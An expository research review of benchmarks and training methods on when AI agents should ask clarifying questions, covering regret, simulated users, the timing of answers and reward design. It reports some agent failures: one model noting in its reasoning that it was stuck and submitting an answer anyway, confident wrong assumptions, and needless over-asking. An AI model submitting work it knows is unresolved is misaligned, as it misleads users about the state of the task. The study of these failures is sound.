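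A fact can change the outcome a lot and still not be worth learning, because it may leave the best plan unchanged. In a candy-blending task, the best possible profit is $2,800. It would be $3,250 at the glucose syrup price in the records, but the best blend would be the same, so the new syrup price has a regret of 0. The price of maltose changes the best blend, and its regret is 0.093 once the agent knows the other facts.

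Minimax regret needs no probabilities, unlike the value of information. *UCP-Networks* (2013) uses it to decide what to ask people about their preferences, and stops asking when the regret is low enough or when no question would reduce it by more than the penalty for asking it. The drawback is that an unlikely fact counts as much as a likely one. If ignoring a road closure has a regret of 1 and the road has a 1% chance of being closed, minimax regret still counts the full 1, although ignoring the closure loses at most 0.01 on average.

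### Why facts can't always be valued one at a time

One of the tasks is to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles over the shortest total distance. Tang and colleagues calculate each fact's regret twice, first for an agent that knows only the records and then for one that knows all the other hidden facts:

| Hidden fact | Regret alone | Regret with the other facts known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
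| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

The first two facts only rule out plans, so their regret is the increase in the shortest possible distance. The 10:00 deadline makes the best plan 35.3% longer if the agent knows nothing else, but 0.7% longer if it knows the other facts. The ride limit doesn't lengthen the best plan by itself, but makes it 14.1% longer when the other facts hold.

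A smaller made-up example shows how this can happen:

| Plan | Distance | Vehicle 1 is back at | Longest ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 km | 11:00 | 20 minutes |
| B | 110 km | 9:50 | 35 minutes |
| C | 130 km | 9:50 | 20 minutes |

The ride limit alone has no regret, because A is the best plan with or without it. But once the 10:00 deadline rules out A, the ride limit forces the agent to switch from B to C, for a regret of 20/110, or 0.18. The deadline alone has a regret of 0.10, but this drops to 0 if the agent already knows that a closed road rules out A, because it will choose B anyway.

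An agent that valued each fact separately would ask about the deadline but not the ride limit, and would then submit plan B, which breaks the limit. One-step lookahead fails the same way in the tiger problem, and *UCP-Networks* acknowledges this weakness in its method.

A low regret doesn't make a fact safe to ignore either. Suppose the agent knows everything about the rides except the 10:00 deadline. The shortest plan it can find will miss the deadline and have a loss of 1, even though the deadline's regret is only 0.007. Regret measures the loss of the safest plan, and the agent will look for that plan only if it suspects the deadline might exist. An agent that suspects this can accept a route that is 0.7% longer instead of asking.

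Tang and colleagues call the third fact in the ride-planning table a twin. It has the same form as the fact about vehicle 1 and seems equally important, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that asks about everything will find both facts, so the benchmark can distinguish agents that ask useful questions from agents that only ask many.

### How four models did

The researchers tested four models with a simulated operator calibrated on people's replies. Each model did every task once by asking the operator questions, with up to two revisions if the operator rejected its plan. It also did every task once with all the hidden facts in the initial request.

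| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss after revisions | Loss when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5–28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from facts they hadn't found out. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also struggled to solve the larger problems, with a loss of 0.59 on 17 of them even when it had every fact.

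Before their first plan, the three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash rarely asked, and learned 3% of the relevant facts and 0% of the twins. This preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. It asked 11.2 questions per task on these problems, more than on any of the smaller sets.

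Each task was run only once, so these gaps are uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest gap, 52% against 41%, but the 95% intervals overlap (42–63% and 30–53%).

The comparison with twins also seems somewhat harsh, because an agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer. Vehicle 2's deadline of 10:40 doesn't change the best plan, but a 9:30 deadline might have, so asking about it could be reasonable. The value of information averages over all possible answers, whereas the regret of most facts here compares only the true value with the recorded one. Even an ideal agent would probably uncover some twins.

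An agent could still choose better questions by using the solver it already has. It could move each vehicle's deadline slightly earlier, check which changes break its plan, and ask about those deadlines. Tang and colleagues suggest a questioner guided by regret as a natural next step.

### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what to ask

Two other benchmarks test how well models choose a question, without requiring them to plan. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models puzzles that each lack exactly one fact. In an example of the simplest kind, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many are left. It should ask how many she started with. The model chooses its question from a list, so a program can mark the choice right or wrong.

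The best models of 2024 and early 2025 chose correctly in over 90% of the school math problems, but in at most 50% of the logic puzzles and 47% of the block-stacking puzzles. A simple search program that looked ten steps deep got 99.8% on the logic puzzles and 93.9% on the block-stacking puzzles.

Weak reasoning doesn't fully explain these scores. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic puzzles that GPT-4o could solve once it had the missing fact, the model chose the right question only 27% of the time, the same as on the full set. On the block puzzles, this restriction raised its score from 24% to 33%.

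Li and colleagues also gave models a mixture of complete and incomplete problems and let them answer "not sure". About 42% of the block puzzles lacked a fact, but three leading models answered "not sure" less than 5% of the time. Models that were better at noticing that a fact was missing were only slightly better at identifying which one, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.29 across the four kinds of problem.

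*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends this approach to problems with several missing facts, using a test suite called MT-InfoSeek. Suppose each animal on a farm gets three cups of feed a day over three meals, and the second meal used 25 cups in total. To work out how much feed is left for the third meal, a model needs both the number of animals and how much feed the first meal used.

The models in this study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, classified only 0.6% of incomplete logic problems as complete, though a model that always said something was missing would make no such errors. The models were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

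The models had even more trouble naming the missing facts. No model picked the exact set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% with three. Telling them how many to look for helped only a little.

Stopping too soon seems to be a bigger problem for models than starting with bad questions. When a model's first question didn't ask for a needed fact but its second did, the model usually went on to collect enough information almost as often as when it started well. With three missing facts, the accuracy of the first three questions no longer predicted which models would succeed, but models that kept asking for longer tended to do better.

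The order of the questions mattered in medical problems based on clinical guidelines, where one finding determines what to check next. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they collected every fact. MT-InfoSeek treats all questions as equally expensive, so it can't show whether another test would have been worth its cost.

*Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) tests whether agents uncover hidden requirements before they write an optimization model. The paper's own agent keeps a list of gaps to guide its questions. This helped most in a structured multiple-choice setting and less consistently with free-form questions. The agent still sometimes filled gaps with unstated assumptions.

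### Why revised plans hide poor asking

Revisions narrowed the differences in loss between the models in Ask2Decide. Three of them began with losses of 0.60 to 0.82 and finished at 0.42 to 0.45. On the medium-sized tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash began with a much higher loss than GPT-6.1 Sol (0.63 compared with 0.27) but finished with a lower one (0.01 compared with 0.13).

An agent can learn from a rejection that its plan conflicts with something, and often which part of the plan is at fault. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions on the easy tasks, yet its loss there fell from 0.89 to 0.28 after rejections. Someone who saw only the final plans would wrongly conclude that it had learned a lot by asking.

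Tang and colleagues told the agents that the first plan would be carried out, so they use that plan to measure asking and report the final plan separately, as a measure of recovery. Proposing a plan and waiting for corrections could be a sensible strategy if rejecting a plan takes the operator no longer than answering a question. But a real dispatcher may not discover a mistake until the vehicle is already on the road.

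Another option is to score the whole conversation, as *One More Turn, Less Regret* does (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The assistant gets 1 point for identifying what the user meant and loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful questions. Regret here is the difference between this score and a reference planner's, so it measures a strategy for asking questions rather than the value of learning a particular fact. The length penalty counts only what the assistant writes, so a short question adds almost nothing to it, even if the user has to search through old emails to answer.

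### How people answer

Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as operators in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, to see how real operators reply. Because the participants weren't experts, the researchers let them see the hidden facts and a check of each plan against the true conditions.

After a wrong plan, 43% of participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A default simulated operator, a language model working from a single prompt, left out that fact only 7% of the time, so the agent had to find the correction itself much more often with people. Participants had been asked to answer only specific questions, which may have encouraged them to hold back. None of them depended on the plan, either, so a real dispatcher might explain more.

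In this study, the difference in replies barely affected the final plans, which were infeasible in six of the 79 sessions with people and four of the 66 runs with the default operator. The first plans differed more. They were infeasible in 33% of the sessions with people and 48% of the runs with the default operator, so the simulated user made the first attempt harder.

The researchers then built CalOp, the simulated operator used in their main tests. A program sets how CalOp reacts, at rates taken from the human sessions, and a language model selects the facts and writes the reply. CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. On a combined measure of 11 features, its replies were about twice as close to people's as the default operator's were.

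CalOp's more human-sounding replies don't guarantee realistic results. In the main benchmark, 16 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 24 first plans on the smaller tasks were infeasible with CalOp. That is about twice the rate with people on what seem to be mostly the same tasks. The agent also used a different solver than it did with people, and CalOp had an added filter against broad questions, so CalOp's way of replying may not explain the higher rate. Still, the 58–98% figure may overstate how often first plans would fail with real operators.

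Simulated users can also make agents look better than they are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of which gave more information at once and complained less. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

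The size of the error depends on the simulator and the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 67% to 76% when only the model playing the customer changed. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of this shift is expected when tasks are chosen by their results in just five runs.

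The agent also succeeded more often with participants who spoke Standard American English (51% of tasks) than with those who spoke African American Vernacular English (39%). The simulated customers represented the second group less accurately, so a correction based on the average user could still be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. The human sessions in Ask2Decide can't test a ranking because they involved only one agent.

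## Long computer tasks: how often agents ask, and when an answer still helps

Most computer tasks have no solver that can find the best result with and without a given detail. Researchers can instead estimate how much the detail matters by removing it from a task that agents usually complete and counting how often agents fail without it. Two benchmarks from the data company Scale AI do this for tasks with many steps.

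### Removing details and seeing which ones matter

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, took tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real code. A language model split each instruction into separate pieces of information, of four kinds:

- goal, what the agent should produce;
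- constraint, such as a threshold or a time limit;
- input, such as which file or database to use;
- context, background knowledge such as who "the team" is.

The model also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how badly the task would suffer without each piece (its criticality) and how easily an agent could fill it in (its guessability). Each piece's priority for removal was criticality × (1 − guessability). A program then deleted one or two pieces.

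The researchers used these guesses only to select candidates. To find out which gaps mattered, they ran agents several times on each shortened task with nobody to ask. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if only some succeeded, and benign if all did. They discarded cases where the deletion had produced a different but valid task, as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users". This left 285 tasks, of which 121 were outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

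The labels are a rough measure of the value of information, since an answer about a benign gap would change nothing. They also depend on the agents tested, because a gap that makes one agent fail may be harmless to a better one that finds the answer in a folder.

Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, who knew the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its judgment about everything else. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

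| Model | MCP-Atlas: attempts with a question | Solved without and with the tool | SWE-Bench Pro: attempts with a question | Solved without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

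With complete instructions, these models solved 87–100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks, so their questions recovered much of the loss but not all of it. On code repair, GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often and the only one that improved much. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on one benchmark and 11% on the other, so a model's tendency to ask doesn't seem to be fixed.

To penalize over-asking, Pu and colleagues divided each model's improvement by its number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet 0.17. This ratio favors models that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio in the study, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts and gained 4.8 points. Opus 4.5 asked in 48% and gained 7.1 points, but its ratio was 0.08. Subtracting a penalty for each question from the gain would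 instead favor Opus if the penalty were small enough. The researchers leave that calculation to future work.

They also had a language model look for faults in the attempts where an agent asked something. It found over-asking in 38% of these attempts by GPT-5.2 and under-asking in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. These figures exclude attempts without a question, so they probably understate under-asking, especially for the models that asked least.

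In a side test, the program replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them. These phrases could be harder for agents than deletions, because agents often made a confident but wrong assumption when an obvious gap might have prompted them to ask.

### Gaps that appear only after work has begun

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", which are gaps or conflicts that trained annotators wrote into the task by hand. For example, one query refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", and other tasks contain two conflicting requirements.

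In HiL-Bench, a blocker had to be realistic and have a single correct answer that the agent couldn't guess or find by searching. Models also had to fail each task at least 95% of the time if they couldn't ask, and at least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time with every answer supplied. LHAW keeps some harmless gaps to see whether agents ask about them, while HiL-Bench tries to exclude them all.

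Agents can find many blockers only by inspecting their environment. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

HiL-Bench scores questions by precision, the share that concern a real blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a task has k blockers, and m of an agent's n questions each settle a different one, the formula reduces to:

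Ask-F1 = 2m / (n + k)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions scores 8/55, or 0.15, while an agent that asks one question and resolves one of the five blockers scores 2/6, or 0.33.

One more question raises the expected Ask-F1 score only if its chance of settling a new blocker is more than half the current score. Suppose an agent has settled three of four blockers with four questions, for a score of 0.75. To raise its expected score, it should ask again only if the chance is above 37.5%. But the task will fail without the fourth answer, and a user willing to answer ten questions to get a working program would want the agent to ask at any chance above 10%. Ask-F1 discourages both silence and endless questions, but its balance between them doesn't depend on the stakes or the user's time.

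| Model and task | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions about a blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
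| Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, code | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

Success falls so steeply partly because an agent needs every answer to complete a task. If Opus 4.6 found each of four blockers 61% of the time, independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks. Its actual success rate was 39%.

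The GPT models usually failed because they didn't detect that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of its failures in one category, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Gemma 2 also failed to act on its reasoning in the bandit games, where it worked out the right button and pressed another.

### Newer models

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved within three attempts.

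Some of the rise may come from changes in the testing, since Opus 4.6's score is now 38.3 but was 24 in the leaderboard's older commentary. Developers could also have trained on the two-thirds of the tasks that are public. Each agent receives instructions that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve, so a high score shows that a model asks well when instructed to.

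In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still stop asking too soon. They built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. In each task, an agent questions a simulated client, decides when to stop, and then writes the software without further help. Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks (67%), followed by Claude Opus 5 (63%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (60%).

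When the agents chose to stop asking questions, the client had fully explained 34–54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. An agent can work out some, but not all, of the rest from the project's files. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% after asking its own, and 75% when it had every requirement from the start. Questions carried no penalty, so saving the client's time can't justify the 26-point gap between the last two results.

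### How quickly an answer loses its value

An answer may also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They describe the loss with a simple bound. Let C(t) be the share of actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. Then:

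value of the answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If 60% of the work so far depended on the missing detail, the answer can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. Answers about a missing goal should lose value fastest, because nearly everything the agent does depends on the goal, while a missing input affects only the steps that use it.

To test this, the researchers took 84 task variants from LHAW and ran four models on them (one of the four on MCP-Atlas only), for more than 6,000 runs in all. They disabled the tool for asking. Instead, a message supplied the missing detail at a set point, worded like an afterthought from the user. They set these points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the number of actions the model needed when it had full instructions. The figures are the share of cases solved within three attempts:

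| Detail supplied | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

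On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through the run as at the start, but no longer helped by 70%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing inputs remains useful until about halfway through.

These figures come from small groups. Each figure for supplying a goal on MCP-Atlas covers 18 pairs of a model and a task. Of these, 14 succeeded when the goal was supplied at 10%, nine at 30%, eight at 50% and seven at 70%. Since up to four models tried each task, the 18 pairs may include as few as five tasks. The drop from 14 to nine is large enough to take seriously, but the later differences are only one pair each. For inputs, the advantage at the halfway point is 0.36 against 0.33, a difference of about one pair in 28.

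The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that any detail supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this. A goal supplied at 90% of the run still gave 0.71, compared with 0.46 without it, perhaps because an agent can go back and edit code. However, some of these repairs took a single action, so all five points for supplying the goal fell at the same moment, which would hide part of any decline. TheAgentCompany's tasks were too hard to settle the matter, since even with full instructions the models solved only 20% of the tasks used to test a missing goal. All the researchers work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, and an independent group needs to repeat the experiment with more tasks.

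Li and colleagues' results on freelance jobs also give some support for asking early. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the jobs when it had to finish asking before it wrote any code, but 26% when it could ask at any point while coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. The agents may also have asked less once they could start coding. Human freelancers also learned most details early, as 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the original conversations.

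Asking early is hard to reconcile with HiL-Bench's finding that agents discover most blockers only by exploring. An agent can do both by first opening files and inspecting a database, which doesn't commit it to any interpretation, and then asking before it produces anything that depends on the answer. It can usually ask about the goal right away.

### Is a question in half of all sessions too many?

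Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the models could ask whenever they liked:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

They call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but it asked questions in only 52 of its 100 sessions, and every task was missing information. Some of the gaps were benign, so the ideal rate was probably below 100%. Showing that 52% is too high would require a count of needless questions, which the study doesn't provide. LHAW's 38% suggests that GPT-5.2 asks many of them. A model can ask needless questions in some sessions and miss necessary ones in others, so its overall rate can't show which fault is worse.

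Gulati and colleagues also point out that Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. They suggest that the quality of questions may matter more than their number, but acknowledge that something else about the models could explain the difference in success rates.

Rates like these depend heavily on the setup. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks, and the wording of their instructions may also have differed.

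How often an agent asks also depends on the program that runs the model. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents vague instructions for maintaining software and servers. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding program. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied less, from 38.3% in OpenCode to 44.5% in Claude Code. Agents asked more often as it became less clear which object the user meant, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage, although an agent that weighed the value of an answer would respond to both.

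### Questions and interruptions in everyday use

In real use, people can also correct an agent without waiting for a question. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity.

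Users made 32% of interruptions because the agent lacked technical context or needed correcting. If that share holds for experienced users, they step in for this reason in about three turns out of 100, and a timely question from the agent might have prevented some of these interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 5% happened because the requirements changed during the task, which no earlier question could have avoided.

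Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. This is reasonable when mistakes are quick to notice and undo. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a wrong assumption often wastes less time than it takes to read and answer a question. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. An agent that misunderstands the goal at the start of such a turn can waste most of it, especially if the user has stopped watching.

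### Instructions that put a price on questions

Developers influence how often agents ask through training and written guidance. In the first version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed models to ask clarifying questions "when necessary" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). In the February 2025 version, it instructed them to state their assumptions and ask "when appropriate" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Stating an assumption takes less of the user's effort than asking a question, because the user has to reply only if the assumption is wrong.

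OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises programmers to be explicit about when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when further input "could materially change the result", and that it may therefore stop when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions. According to the technology site KOCPC, the guide advises against a blanket "don't ask questions" and recommends listing the assumptions the model may make. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 recommends letting the model make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

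The downside of asking is implicit in all of this advice. "Materially" means that an answer must be worth more than some minimum to justify the question. Giving the model more room on long tasks raises that minimum, which makes sense for questions about details but is risky for questions about the goal, whose answers lost the most value when they came late in the timing study. A list of permitted assumptions can let the model assume details while still requiring it to ask about the goal.

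Pu and colleagues' experiments make it possible to estimate how much a question must help to justify interrupting the user, as implied by a sentence in the model's instructions. They added one of three notes to Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas. One said that the user was waiting to answer questions and that the model should not guess. Another said that the user was working on other things but available. The third said that the user was very busy and that the model should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. They measured the gain in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the model passed.

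The last column compares the four versions. It shows how much a question would have to cost, as a share of the value of one fully completed task, for each to give the best result after subtracting the cost of all its questions:

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking | Best if a question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points | less than 9% of a task |
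| Working but available | 241 | 23.8 points | never best |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points | 9–32% |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points | 32–40% |

For example, agents without a note asked 62 more questions than those with the "very busy" note and scored 6.6 points higher. Over 300 attempts, that is about 20 more completed tasks, or 0.32 of a task per extra question. Using the "very busy" note therefore makes sense only if answering a question is at least about a third as bad as losing a task. That may be right for a surgeon during an operation, but it seems high for most office work.

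These estimates are rough because they come from one model on one benchmark, and the smaller differences between the notes could be due to chance. How often Sonnet 4.5 asked varied with the type of gap as well as the user. It asked 0.99 questions per attempt when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was very busy.

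## Training language models to ask

A sentence in the prompt changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions, but models given the same prompt also differ in how often they ask. Much of this difference probably comes from training. Developers commonly have people choose between two replies to the same message, then train the model to write the kind of reply people prefer.

### Why ratings of single replies can favor guessing

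Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that training on raters' preferences discourages questions because raters see only the next reply. Suppose a user asks who won last year's football championship, and 60% of the people who would ask this mean soccer. Raters who mean soccer choose an answer about soccer over a clarifying question, which hasn't yet given them any information. Raters therefore prefer the soccer answer 60–40, although a question followed by the right answer would satisfy everybody.

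To remedy this, they judged a question by the conversation that follows. Several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to the question, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. The question's score is the share of users who get the right answer. In the football example, the question scores 1 and the guess scores 0.6. A direct answer wins ties, so that the model doesn't learn to ask for no reason.

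They tested this on 1,960 factual questions with three small models of the time. The versions below always asked one question, and differed only in how the researchers ranked candidate questions during training. The scores measure how well the final answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 100:

| How training ranked the questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, only imitation of examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
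| By a model trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| By the answers that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ratings of single replies were therefore a poor guide to which question would help. Every version in the table asked every time, so the experiment doesn't show that such ratings make models guess instead of asking. Zhang and colleagues say they only "speculate" that this happens. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3. It would have scored 23.4 if it had asked equally often but chosen at random when to ask, so it had learned much more about what to ask than about when to ask.

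### How the reward shapes the fault

Reinforcement learning can reward whole conversations, but designers have to decide what to reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a shopping game in which a user asks a question such as "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The reward is 1 for identifying the right jacket, −1 for identifying a wrong one, and −0.1 for each clarifying question.

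The table below applies these payoffs to three made-up situations with two jackets, where one question is enough to find out which jacket the user means. In the last situation, the user only wants to know the size, which is the same for both jackets, so either one gives the right answer.

| Situation | Success alone | Information gain | Success minus 0.1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jackets equally likely | ask (1 against 0) | ask (1 bit) | ask (0.9 against 0) |
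| One jacket 98% likely | ask (1 against 0.96) | ask (0.14 bits) | answer (0.96 against 0.9) |
| Equally likely, same size | no difference (1 against 1) | ask (1 bit) | answer (1 against 0.9) |

In theory, the first two rewards lead to over-asking. A reward for success alone doesn't penalize questions, so the agent should ask whenever it has the slightest doubt. A reward for information gain makes it ask even when the answer can't matter. A penalty per question corrects both faults if it reflects the question's burden on the user. If the designers set the penalty at 1.2 when the true burden is 0.1, the agent would under-ask, guessing between two equally likely jackets.

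In practice, rewarding only success can also make a model ask too little, because training reinforces only actions the model tries. A common method samples several attempts at each task and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. If a model asks a question in 1% of its attempts and makes five attempts per task, then on about 95% of tasks no attempt will include a question to reward. The office robot that assumed nobody would answer had the same problem.

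Developers can get around this by first training the model to imitate good examples. However, Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that imitation treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally bad, so the model's behavior doesn't change with the penalty for asking. In their method, a fixed model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a small trained component chooses which to use. This method arrived at the best number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods.

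### Ask-to-Act: a household agent with a cheap question

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fetch objects in simulated homes. In their Ask-to-Act task, the user might say "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" when there are red, white and green cups in several places. The agent has to find the cups and then ask yes-or-no questions about the color, location or size of the one the user wants.

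The agent is a small vision-language model with half a billion parameters, trained for 50 million steps in 63 simulated scenes. For each task, a larger language model with access to the simulator's hidden records lists the necessary steps and every efficient sequence of questions. The agent's reward is then:

- 10 for completing the task;
- 2.5 for each necessary step, such as picking up the right cup;
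- up to 1 in total for useful questions, divided equally among the number the task requires;
- −0.05 for each question beyond that number;
- −0.01 for every action.

The researchers tested the agent in new scenes, and then on new tasks that required more questions than those in training. They compared it with GPT-4o, which also saw the camera images, and with the same small model trained to imitate about 40,000 successful runs. They also tried two simpler rewards:

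| Agent | Success, new scenes | Questions asked ÷ minimum | Success, new tasks | Questions asked ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| Imitation | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Success reward only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Rewards for steps only | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

The agent trained with only a success reward asked no questions and succeeded in 0% of new scenes. Picking a cup at random and delivering it correctly would have succeeded 37.3% of the time, so the agent had not learned to fetch things at all, and its lack of questions doesn't show that it had learned that questions weren't useful. It presumably completed too few tasks in training to learn what led to success.

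The agent rewarded for its steps but not for its questions over-asked the most. It asked almost four times as many questions as necessary, yet its success rate was close to the 33.7% of an agent that couldn't ask at all. With an extra reward for useful questions, the agent learned to ask well.

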